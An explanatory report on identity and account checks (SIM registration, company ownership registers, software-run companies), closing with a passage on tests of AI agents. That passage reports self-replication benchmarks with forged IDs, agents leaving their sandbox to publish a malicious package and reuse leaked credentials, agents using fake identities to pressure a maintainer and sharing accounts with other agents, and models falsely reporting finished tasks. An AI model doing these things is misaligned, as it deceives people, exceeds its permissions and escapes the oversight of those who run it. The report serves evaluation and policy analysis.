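Governments often justify SIM registration as a way to make fraud harder. The main evidence for this is the high price of phone codes in Japan and Australia, where people need photo ID to buy a SIM card. But SIM cards are also expensive there, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ID rule raises the price of codes.

Russia's experience suggests that identification alone may achieve little. The country already kept records of who held each number, yet Russian codes averaged only $0.08 in the year to July 2025. According to Business Magazine's *From September 1, Russians will be able to establish a self-ban* (2025), almost 25,000 people held about 6 million numbers at the start of 2025, an average of about 240 each. Since one identified person could hold hundreds of numbers, the checks did little to limit supply.

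In April 2025, Russia limited each person to 20 numbers. Those 25,000 people could keep at most 500,000 numbers, so at least 5.5 million of their numbers exceeded the limit. Codes remained cheap in the Cambridge averages, but those cover only about four months after the limit began and would not show a late rise in prices.

A second law, in force since 1 September 2025, bans people from passing their phone numbers to others. Meduza's *With scams flourishing in wartime Russia, lawmakers crack down* explains that the law exempts relatives and brief, unpaid loans of a phone. Related provisions cover login details and one-time codes. An ordinary offender faces a fine of 30,000 to 50,000 roubles, or about $380 to $630, and people who organise an illegal scheme can go to prison for up to three years. At $0.08 a code, someone would have to sell 4,750 codes to cover the smallest fine.

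In response to this law, sellers suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but the University of Cambridge notes that those operating from Russia continued to offer numbers from other countries. Buyers who didn't care about the country could switch from a Russian number to a British one for only about two cents more, based on average prices. Some trade in Russian numbers may also have moved to private channels that the index doesn't cover.

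An unusual exception in the law lets Russians share login details with another person who will use a service lawfully on their behalf or with their permission. This could cover an assistant who manages a shop's account, but it isn't clear whether a software agent would count as "another person".

Evidence on whether the rules reduced fraud is much weaker. www1.ru (2026) quotes a Russian official who says that crimes using mobile phones fell after Russia let people block remote SIM registrations in their names. That measure took effect on the same day as the ban on transferring numbers, and the official has an interest in presenting the policy as a success. Police opened the first criminal case under the transfer law in October 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens First Criminal Case Under New SIM Card Transfer Law* (2025) reports that the suspect allegedly used fake powers of attorney, which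 suggests that false papers can undermine registration too.

The rules also make it harder for some honest people to get a SIM card. According to HSE University's *SIM cards*, foreigners in Russia need a passport with a notarised translation, a social insurance number, migration papers, an account on the state services website, verified biometrics and their phone's serial number. A new arrival who lacks one of these may be unable to get a local SIM card, and so unable to open any account that requires a Russian number.

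Registration can also make people easier to watch. International IDEA's *Russian Federation* (2025) describes Max, a messaging app that the Russian government launched while blocking calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. Max requires a Russian or Belarusian phone number, collects extensive user data and doesn't encrypt messages. If each number is registered to a named person, the authorities can link messages to names much more easily. Meduza's *No more phone sharing VPN ads or foreign agent teachers* (2025) covers a wider set of restrictions that began on 1 September and argues that fraud was mainly a pretext for most of them.

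On this evidence, registration without a limit on numbers probably does little against bulk abuse. Adding a limit and a ban on transfers can make one country's numbers scarcer, but everyone in that country loses some privacy, including people who would never have sold a code.

### Banning the equipment

The UK has made it illegal to possess or supply a SIM farm without a good reason. The ban covers devices that can use five or more SIM cards, at once or by switching between them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and courts in England and Wales can impose an unlimited fine. Jackson's *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (2026) reported in November that the ban was in force. Some businesses use such devices legitimately, and the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), issued in July, gives guidance on these uses.

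This approach does not affect ordinary phone users, and it lets police act when they find the equipment, without first proving how its owner used it. Jackson describes an investigation in which a mobile operator identified suspected farms from activity on its network. Police made eight arrests and recovered more than a million stolen card details. The case concerned scam texts, though, so it is little evidence of whether the ban will reduce the supply of verification codes.

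That supply doesn't depend on equipment in Britain. The network that police raided in Latvia rented out numbers from more than 80 countries, which suggests that a farm abroad could use British SIM cards, and anyone can still buy those without identification. The price of a British code would be a better test of the ban than the number of arrests, and the Cambridge researchers have proposed using their index this way.

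Ofcom will add further rules in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Ofcom Announces New Rules to Combat Mobile Messaging Scams* (2026). From 18 January it will limit how many messages can be sent from pay-as-you-go SIM cards, and from 15 July it will require identity checks on companies that send texts in bulk. These rules should make it harder to send scam texts. The volume limits may not much affect people who open fake accounts, because they mainly need to receive texts.

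### The weakest country a service accepts

An account opened in one country can usually be used in another. If a global service treats all accounts alike, someone who wants many can open them in the country with the cheapest phone numbers, the least thorough document checks or no law requiring age checks.

The marketplace could refuse foreign numbers, but that would hurt tourists, students and recent immigrants. Suppose 5% of its 95,000 genuine applicants have only a foreign number. Turning away these 4,750 people would cost $47,500, at $10 per applicant. If 5,000 abusive accounts each cause $20 of harm, the rule pays for itself only if it prevents at least 48% of that harm.

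The marketplace could instead ask only applicants with foreign numbers for a document. Suppose all 5,000 abusive applicants use foreign numbers. The marketplace would then check 9,750 people at $1.50 each and lose the 20% of genuine ones who give up. This would cost $24,125, so the check would have to prevent only 24% of the harm to break even. However, the marketplace would demand more from honest foreigners than from its other customers, and abusers who could afford Japanese numbers would avoid the check.

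Telegram and WhatsApp let other users see which country a phone number comes from, which may explain why verification codes for those services became more expensive before elections. Facebook doesn't, so a cheap foreign number works as well there as a local one.

The Cambridge researchers suggest that platforms label each account's country of origin, as X has begun to do. Faking a label based on the phone number would cost as much as a number from the right country. At the index's averages, a Japanese label would cost about 50 times as much to fake as a British one, so the label would protect Japanese users much better. A label based on the internet connection could be faked differently, because many sellers also offer ways to disguise where a user is connecting from. Either label could mislead people about an honest user who has moved abroad.

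Services can also share information about particular suspicious accounts, which avoids treating everyone from one country as a risk. In the speech *Economic Crime Plan launched*, the UK's fraud minister, Hanson (2026), said that sharing 1,000 such signals had led technology companies to remove 50,000 fraudulent accounts. He didn't say how many removals were mistakes. The total is about a thousandth of the nearly 50 million accounts that the Latvian network's phone numbers had helped its customers create.

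## Companies as account holders, and whether software can stand behind one

Some of the marketplace's sellers will be companies. Suppose Ana Ruiz starts a limited company to sell refurbished bicycles and applies for an account in its name. The law treats a company as a separate person, so it can own the bicycles, sign contracts, sue a buyer who doesn't pay and hold accounts of its own. The marketplace can look it up in a public register within minutes. The entry shows that the company exists, but the marketplace can't match a company to a passport photo, and the entry may not show who makes its decisions.

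Control of a company can also change while its account stays the same. If Ruiz sells her shares, the company keeps its name, contracts and logins, and an agent that handled its listings for her can keep handling them for the new owner. One legal scholar has argued that a US company could even continue with no owner, directed by software alone.

### Who is behind a company

Founders create a company by filing its name, address and a few other details with a government register. In the UK that is Companies House, and in the US it is an office in whichever state the founders choose. Registration identifies the company, but not necessarily its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, perhaps through several other companies.

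Ownership rules usually cover anyone with about 25% or more of the shares or votes, and include a separate test for people who control the company in some other way. Five partners with 20% each all fall below the ownership threshold. Under the US rules for banks, someone who owns 60% of a parent company that owns 40% of the customer also falls below it, because her indirect stake is 24%. British law would count her, since it treats the majority owner of a parent as holding the parent's whole stake.

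When a company opens an account, a US bank must identify each individual who owns at least 25% of it, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. The bank verifies their identities much as it would for personal customers, but it can generally accept the company's word that these are the right people to check. A nominee, who is named as an owner in place of the real one, can therefore pass the check with his own passport.

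In February 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes office, stopped requiring US banks to repeat this check for every new account. Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) lists the three occasions when banks must still do it: when the company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. If Ruiz's company opens a second account after she has sold it, the bank may still have her on file as the owner.

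### What formation firms used to ask

Many founders pay a specialist firm to register their company. In their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe how they tested whether these firms identified their customers, as international standards already expected them to. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

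The researchers randomly assigned versions of the email to firms, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a country with little corruption. Other versions mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, offered to pay extra for confidentiality, or gave the consultant a background that suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

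In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification. In 22%, they did not ask for any identity documents, so someone who kept writing to firms would need fewer than five replies, on average, to find one that didn't ask for any. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the US and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more careful, and offering them extra money made them much less likely to demand certified documents.

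The researchers stopped before buying any companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The percentages also leave out firms that never replied, some of which may have ignored the email because it looked suspicious.

The figures are now out of date. In 2022 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets these standards, told countries to make ownership information available to their authorities through a register or an equally efficient system. Since then, the UK has begun verifying the identities of the people named on its register, while the US built a federal ownership database and then exempted almost every company from reporting to it.

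### Three registers compared

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the register asks about | Directors and beneficial owners | Directors, with beneficial owners in a central national register | Varies by state; few states ask for owners |
| How it checks identity | Photo document, security questions or an authorised firm | National methods, such as a notary or electronic identification | Most states don't |
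| Who can see the owners | Anyone | Authorities, banks and others with a legitimate interest | Mainly federal authorities, for the few companies that still report |
| What could change next | Checks on people who file for companies, from November 2027 at the earliest | Common definition of a beneficial owner from July 2027 | A lawsuit could restore federal reporting |

### The UK verifies the people named

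Since 18 November 2025, new directors of UK companies and "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, have had to verify their identity. Existing ones had deadlines spread over the following year. Companies House's *Making identity verification simple secure and trusted* (2025) describes three routes: an app, security questions answered online, or photo identification taken to a post office. NIST would not accept the security questions as verification. The app takes less than two and a half minutes on average, and Companies House accepts a biometric passport from any country.

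Each person then receives a code and uses it to link their verified identity to every company role they hold. Companies House tells people to keep the code secure but acknowledges that they may have to share it with whoever files for them. It doesn't yet verify those filers and, according to Mondaq's *Company Law*, won't start before November 2027. Ruiz could therefore leave her company's paperwork to an accountant or an agent, and the register would show only that she had verified her identity.

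ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements by 11 November 2026. Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, or about 83% of those on the register, leaving roughly 2.5 million unverified. Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* notes that appointments are roles, and that one person may hold several.

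The checks have improved the register's data. Companies House made more than 75,000 corrections to personal details, and it says better detection stopped over 2,700 suspicious incorporations. It doesn't say how many of those were fraudulent, or whether their founders tried again elsewhere.

The penalties so far are small. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* describes the first three convictions, in September 2026. One director was fined £166 after continuing to act for about nine months past her deadline to verify her identity. A colleague who had verified his own identity was fined £307, partly for failing to stop her. All three were real people whom the authorities could find. Fines this small may persuade a forgetful director to comply, but they would do little to deter someone using a company for fraud.

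A nominee can also pass the UK check honestly, because it confirms the named person's identity but not whether the company named the right person. The check does not yet cover some layers of ownership. Mondaq's *New Requirements To Verify Your Identity With Companies House* lists companies that act as directors, and the officers of companies that own others, among those to be checked later. However, every UK company must have at least one human director, so the record should include a verified person.

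### EU registers and who can read them

EU countries check company founders in different ways. German founders have traditionally appeared before a notary, but they can now form a standard private company by video, with the notary comparing their face to the portrait stored on their identity document's chip. Since the early 2020s, EU law has required every member state to let founders form at least some types of company online, so their identity can be checked without a visit.

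Separate central registers list companies' beneficial owners, and a 2018 EU law opened these registers to the public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down public access in November 2022 because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive instead gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put those access rules into national law. The directive also requires registers to verify what companies report and lets them inspect business premises.

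This duty goes further than confirming that a named person exists, since an inspector can ask whether that person really runs the company. How thoroughly it is carried out will probably vary with each register's staff and budget. A marketplace may not qualify to see the register, and would then have to ask the seller for the same information.

### The US abandons most federal reporting

US states compete for company registrations, and most ask for neither the owners' names nor proof of identity. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act. From January 2024, companies had to send FinCEN their owners' names, birth dates and addresses, with an image of an identity document. They also had to name at least one individual with substantial control over the company. The law didn't require a selfie or other check that the document belonged to the person named, but investigators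 would at least have had names to follow up.

The US requirement that companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN originally covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted every company formed in the US, which left about 20,000 formed abroad. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Even the companies still covered don't have to report owners who are US persons.

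The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the change relieves millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. FinCEN also plans to delete the information US persons have already supplied. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) argues that the reports help police trace criminals who hide behind shell companies, which exist on paper but do little business.

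The legal dispute is mainly about how far FinCEN's power to exempt companies extends. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* summarises the states' claim that Congress never authorised FinCEN to exempt more than 99.9% of the companies covered. The Treasury relies on a clause that lets it exempt any class of companies whose reports would not be highly useful against crime. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemptions stand while the case continues, and that it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

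The bank's check is therefore the main point at which a US company must name a human. FinCEN still calls the check an important control, but has to revise the rule that requires it to fit the narrower reporting requirement. A company that never opens a bank account may never have to name a human.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a US law professor, has argued that software could control a company without any human owner. His argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form whose owners are called members. Members can settle most of an LLC's internal rules in a contract called an operating agreement. In his 2015 article *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern set out four steps:

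1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement for the company.
3. The agreement commits the company to act as a particular piece of software determines.
4. The person withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

If the argument holds, the software could in effect own property and sign contracts through the company without becoming a legal person itself, because the company already is one.

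The fourth step is the doubtful one. A model statute that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. But it lets the operating agreement replace most of the statute's rules, and this one is not on its list of exceptions. Bayern concludes that an agreement can keep the company going indefinitely. If a state requires a member, he suggests that two such companies could each be the other's member.

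Matthew Scherer argued in his 2018 article *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that Bayern's reading takes the statutes' wording out of context, and that legislatures did not mean to let software acquire legal personhood indirectly. On this view, the 90 days are meant to let a company that has lost its last member find another. The model statute offers some support, because it defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members. Bayern can answer that there was a member when the agreement began, but with nobody left to enforce or amend it, a judge might well decide that it had lapsed.

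Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's legal conclusion but worried about the consequences. In *Algorithmic Entities*, also from 2018, he argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, where having nobody to arrest is most useful. The software could trade and accumulate wealth behind the company's identity. LoPucki also thought governments would struggle to respond, because companies can move between jurisdictions that compete for their fees, and the US in particular can't tell who controls the companies it registers.

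Bayern's reading of the law is contested, and no court appears to have upheld a memberless company run by software. Scherer's reading seems more likely to prevail, since a judge who accepted Bayern's would have to let a contract defeat the apparent purpose of the statute. Even if Bayern is right about the statute, the company would have trouble opening an account at a US bank. It would have no owner with a 25% stake for the bank to verify, but the bank must also verify one individual who manages the company, and software doesn't qualify.

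Some of LoPucki's worries don't depend on who wins that argument. A human could remain the only member, sign whatever the bank requires and never look at the company again. Software could then make every decision, and the register would show nothing unusual. The 2026 exemption also strengthens his point about the US government's ignorance.

### Registering the agent's company

A newer proposal would let software run companies openly but require human owners. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call such a company an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. The proposal would need new law, at least for ordinary corporations, since states such as Delaware require every director to be a natural person.

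Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, which its human owner would first give to an AI manager. The manager could pass limited permissions to other agents, for instance to buy parts but not to borrow money. A contract or payment would count as the company's act only if it carried the certificate. A court could then trace the act to the company, and then to its owner, without identifying which of several thousand program copies had been involved.

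Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human "thin" identity. They also want a "thick" identity, which would distinguish one AI actor from another, so that the law could penalise the one that did the harm. They expect thick identity to emerge from ownership. An A-corp's managers would need its money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would avoid sharing control with agents that might spend those resources on something else. Badly run A-corps would waste their resources and disappear. The threat of damages would then deter the surviving A-corps, because paying damages would leave less for their managers' goals.

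The second argument is a prediction about how agents will behave, and no A-corp exists to test it. An agent might also run up large losses in a company that has little money left to take. The link to a human is more practical, but if an owner can register under a false name or use a nominee, the certificate will lead to the wrong person. A valid certificate, like a password, shows only that the act came from something with access to it. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt the scheme voluntarily, and discuss legal mandates.

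In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each AI system as a legal object instead of giving it a company to run. Each system would be tied to one or more identified legal persons and have machine-readable terms that a computer checks when the system acts. The responsible person could revoke the system's authority. But a legal person can be a company, so an investigator might still have to find the humans behind that company.

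### Vietnam's identification codes

Vietnam has moved towards registering software as well as people. VCI Legal's *Ministry of Public Security Seeks Public Comments on the Draft Law* (2026) describes a July 2026 draft law that would let applications, software and many other things receive their own identification codes. Each code would have to be linkable to the code of the lawful owner or manager.

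The draft covered software in general, not agents specifically. If a code belonged to an application, a thousand running copies might share it, so the code would help identify the owner but not the copy that had acted. By August, the ministry had separated compulsory identification from voluntary. *Electronic Identification and Authentication Law to ensure long-term stability for digital infrastructure* (Do, 2026) reported that some low-risk objects would fall in the voluntary group. That draft also banned people from selling, renting or lending electronic identities.

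The National Assembly passed the law on 20 November 2026 by 473 of the 478 votes cast, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Bắt buộc xác thực danh tính điện tử quốc gia*. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The newspaper adds that identifying a thing doesn't create or change anyone's rights over it, so a code would not make software an owner. VietNamNet's *Từ tháng 7/2027, tài khoản mạng xã hội phải được xác thực* lists digital assets among the things the final law can identify, but doesn't mention software by name or the link to an owner's code. Only the July draft is therefore certain to include that link.

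The final law does require people and organisations that trade online in listed sectors, including banking, e-commerce and social media, to link their accounts to a national electronic identity. Biometric Update's *Vietnam mandates digital ID checks for social media, banking, ecommerce* reports that a separate decree already sets deadlines for existing accounts: the end of 2026 for most covered sectors and 30 June 2027 for banks. An undeclared agent could still use a linked account, but the authorities would know who held the account.

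### Where a human is still needed

| Step | What software can do | Where a human comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Hold digital money | Create a wallet and spend from it | Usually at an exchange that converts the money |
| Form a US company | Prepare and submit the papers | A legal person must form it, but most states don't verify who that is |
| Form a UK company | Prepare the papers | At least one human director must verify their identity |
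| Open a company bank account in the US | Fill in the application | The bank must verify at least one individual who runs the company |
| Run the company | Trade, answer customers and file routine forms | When a bank, register or court asks for someone responsible |

Creating a wallet is the only step software can complete without using anyone's legal identity. Wherever the law requires a person, the software needs a human or a company that already exists. Banks and Companies House enforce this requirement strictly, while a US state that accepts a form without checking who signed it enforces it much more loosely.

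But once a company has its accounts, the human has much less to do. A UK director who has verified her identity once doesn't have to repeat the check each year, and a US bank may not ask about ownership again for years. Software could keep a company trading long after its owner had lost interest or died, as long as it paid the fees and nothing prompted a review.

If Ruiz's company wants payouts, the marketplace could ask it to name a human who controls it, put that person through the same check as an individual seller, and repeat the check when the company changes its directors or payout account. A willing nominee would still pass, but the marketplace would have a real person to contact and could stop the payouts if that person stopped answering.

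## Testing the checks against AI agents

A bank's rules show where its checks should stop software, but only a trial can show whether they do. Researchers have run a few planned trials. Two security exercises in 2026 also became unplanned trials when the models being tested opened real accounts without being asked to.

### What a result depends on

Reports that an agent got past a CAPTCHA can describe very different events. The best-known example is a 2023 test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 is usually said to have hired a human to solve the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the other human help the model received. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, gave it a budget and an account on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. A researcher suggested hiring someone, and a helper carried out the model's commands in a browser. The test is decent evidence that GPT-4 could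 get a stranger to help, but it provides almost no evidence about whether software could pass a CAPTCHA unaided.

Anyone testing the marketplace's sign-up would have to settle several things in advance, because each can change the result.

| Condition | Choices for the marketplace |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | The account opens, or it is still open a month later and can receive a payout |
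| What the agent starts with | Nothing, an email address, a phone and some money, or an owner's card and documents |
| Safeguards | The model as the public gets it, or with its misuse filters off |
| Site | A simulation, or the live site with its real suppliers |
| Attempts | One, or as many as the agent can make in a day |
| Human help | None, hints, or a person who completes a step |

Testers often switch off the filters that developers put around public models, to measure the most a model can do. The results probably overstate what the public version would do. They are a better guide to a model whose filters someone has removed.

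Retries raise the success rate here as they do for CAPTCHAs. Many tests report "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^10, so a model that succeeds on 6.7% of attempts has a pass@10 of 50%. On a site that locks applicants out after three tries, the same model would get through 19% of the time.

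The best way to report human help is to list who did what and give the success rates with and without it. Otherwise, readers can credit the model with a success that depended on a person's phone number or five minutes of clicking.

### The KYC failure of 2025

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), install itself on other computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access. *RepliBench* splits these abilities into 20 families of tasks. The paper gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in a diagram and 65 in the text.

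Two of the families concern accounts directly. In one, the model had to use simulated email and text-message codes to sign up for Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers. In the other, it had to pass a simple KYC check with a fabricated identity document and a matching selfie.

AISI tested seven leading models. The best model had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when only the hardest variants were counted. Models were good at navigating computing providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the KYC task completely, and AISI concluded that they would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system without human help.

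Many of the identity cards the models produced were much too simple, but AISI noted that image generation had already improved since it ran the tests. It expected KYC scores to rise substantially with later models, so the 2025 failure shouldn't be used to describe a model released in 2026.

A pass on this task would also be limited evidence that an AI agent could pass an IAL2 check, because the task depends on convincing pictures, while IAL2 also depends on reliable records or a digital signature. If current models pass, that would be strong evidence against checks that rely on a photographed document and a selfie, but much weaker evidence against checks that use signed chips or the issuer's own records.

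Some of the failures in RepliBench may have been refusals. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks without doing anything, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. AISI describes this behaviour across the tests, not for the KYC task in particular, but a score of zero alone doesn't show that a model is unable to forge a document, because it may have refused to.

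The simulated sign-up may have been too easy in another way. If the simulation supplies a phone number, it tests whether a model can copy a code into a form, which is trivial, not whether it can get a number. One of the 2026 incidents suggests that getting the number is the hard part for a model with no money.

### Hours at a sign-up form

Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, which required an account.

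Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026) gives the order of the obstacles. The model met a CAPTCHA, then needed an email address, then needed a phone number to get the email address, and then failed another CAPTCHA while trying to get a number. It also tried to obtain money to pay for one, and failed. In the end it registered with a free email address that PyPI accepted. (TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* lists the phone number among PyPI's own requirements, but in Anthropic's account it was needed for the email address.)

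A later and longer assessment by Anthropic (2026) numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881. The model had settled on its plan by action 69 and published the package at about action 1,395, roughly 70% of the run later. Runs in this group of incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. If the model's actions took similar amounts of time, it spent at least about seven hours getting from the plan to publication, whereas a person can usually register for a website in a few minutes.

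Press reports focused on the CAPTCHAs. The published transcript runs to 1,022 pages (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*), and Infobae quotes data scientist Colin Fraser, who put the share spent on CAPTCHAs at about 95%. That can't be the share of actions, since more than a fifth of them came after the package was online, but the puzzles clearly caused long delays.

They did not keep the model out, though. The phone check worked better, since the model never got a number, but probably only because it had no money. A code for a US number cost 26 cents on average in the Cambridge index. The model spent hundreds of actions looking for a number or a way to pay for one, which an agent with its owner's phone or payment card would have had from the start.

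PyPI's sign-up checks failed to stop the model from opening an account, but its security systems removed the package within about an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The quick removal did not prevent harm, because the model used credentials leaked by one of these companies to get into that company's database.

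No human helped with the registration. The model had its usual safety training but ran without the filters that Anthropic puts around its public models. Anthropic says those filters would have blocked the attack.

An agent may also choose to stop at a check, but the evidence for this is mixed. The model wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", then concluded one step later that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Hints that the site was real changed what the model wrote but had no significant effect on what it did. A single line stating bluntly that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route in every replay, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

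A service might therefore deter some agents at almost no cost by stating in plain text on its sign-up form that it is a live public service and doesn't allow automated registration. This is a guess based on one model in one scenario. The notice wouldn't deter an agent whose owner had told it to ignore such notices.

In another replay, the model wrote that it would abort if it encountered identity verification that looked genuine, but it encountered none in the actual run. Anthropic also found that the model's answers to follow-up questions contradicted each other, so its statement is poor evidence that such a check would have stopped it.

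### False identities and inherited accounts

AISI's own testing produced a more worrying case in late July 2026, which AISI disclosed on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security exercise run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

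By run, that is nine of 43 for Mythos 5, one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. These figures are a weak basis for comparing models, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained line of activity.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

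GitHub's sign-up checks evidently did not stop the agent from getting accounts. A person protected the project by reading the code and distrusting it. The false identities were a small Sybil attack. A limit on accounts per person might have prevented it, if GitHub could tell which accounts belonged to the same person.

One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. This weakens any test that counts only sign-ups, because an agent that inherits an account never faces the sign-up check. Reuse also reduces the average time spent per run. If one run spends six hours opening an account and nine later runs reuse it, the average is 36 minutes.

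The test conditions were unusual, so the figure of ten runs in 122 doesn't estimate how often a public model would invent identities while doing an ordinary job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was intentionally given internet access for this test and ran without cyber safeguards. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope, although agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI also can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

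### Small trials with everyday tasks

Trials with errands and odd jobs are closer to what will happen on the marketplace, but the reported ones are tiny. Hannah Fry, a British mathematician and broadcaster, gave an agent called Cass access to real money. According to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly*, CAPTCHAs and other anti-bot measures blocked every attempt to buy 50 paperclips, and the agent ran up more than $100 in processing costs trying. It did launch an online shop to sell mugs.

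If that account is right, the checks stopped a purchase that the agent's owner had asked for and was ready to pay for. The trial can't show how well the agent would have done alone, because it could use Fry's money and name. The agent wrote to a local council under her real name without her permission, using its own email address, so the message appeared to come from a real resident.

Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes an even smaller experiment on simulated websites. Agents had to earn money to keep running, and had different budgets of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. When a work platform asked for a real name and identity, the agent with a million tokens invented a name, birth date, US address and phone number. It also made up a CAPTCHA answer, which the simulator rejected. The agent with 10,000 tokens refused to cheat and earned nothing.

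With so few runs, the difference between the two may be chance. But typing invented details took the agent no effort, and the form itself had no check that could expose them. In NIST's terms, the platform had collected an identity without validating or verifying it.

### How far the evidence agrees

A capability test such as RepliBench can be repeated with each new model, and it records failures as well as successes. But the simulated site may be easier or harder than the real one. Live trials test agents against real defences, but it is often unclear how much of the result was due to the person who lent the agent a card.

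Incidents are good evidence that something is possible on a real website, since nobody arranged for the agent to succeed, but poor evidence of how often it happens. In its first search, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs for cases where a model had reached the internet and got into other people's systems. That search might have missed a model that gave up at a sign-up form.

| Evidence | Setting | Low-assurance checks | KYC |
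|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, RepliBench, 2025 | Simulated services | Strong results on computing providers' websites | Complete failure on a simple version |
| Anthropic, PyPI case, 2026 | Real site, no money, filters off | CAPTCHA and email passed after long delays; no phone number obtained | Not met |
| AISI, July 2026 runs | Real site, filters off | Several false identities created; accounts reused | None reported |
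| Gadget Review, Fry's agent | Real sites, owner's money | Purchases blocked; online shop launched | None reported |
| Inverted Passion | Simulated sites | Invented details submitted; CAPTCHA failed | None reported |

All five rows fit the view that weak sign-up checks fail before KYC does, but they support it only weakly. Only RepliBench tested the same models on both kinds of check, and its KYC task was simple, simulated and set for models that are now old. The incidents show weak checks failing but did not test KYC, so the blank results in the last column are not evidence that KYC held.

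The better reason to expect this order is that IAL2, unlike an email check, requires evidence about a real person. Document checks are still not an absolute barrier, given their error rates in the US government's tests.

The order also stops mattering once someone like Ana Ruiz passes the KYC document check herself and hands the account to her agent. A CAPTCHA at the next login may then be a bigger obstacle for the agent than the document check was.

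### Testing the marketplace's own checks

The marketplace could learn more by running the same model through its own sign-up steps with four sets of starting assets: only a browser; an email address and $5; a working phone and a payment card; and an owner who steps in whenever the agent asks. If success jumps when the agent gets $5, the check mainly requires money. If it jumps only when the owner is available, the check depends on a person, and the marketplace could use a log of the owner's actions to identify which step required one.

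Small samples can mislead. If none of 20 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at a 95% confidence level. With no successes in 100 runs, the upper limit falls to 3%. Even a 3% success rate would yield 30 accounts per thousand attempts, so a marketplace worried about bulk abuse should also record what each attempt costs and whether failed applicants can start again.

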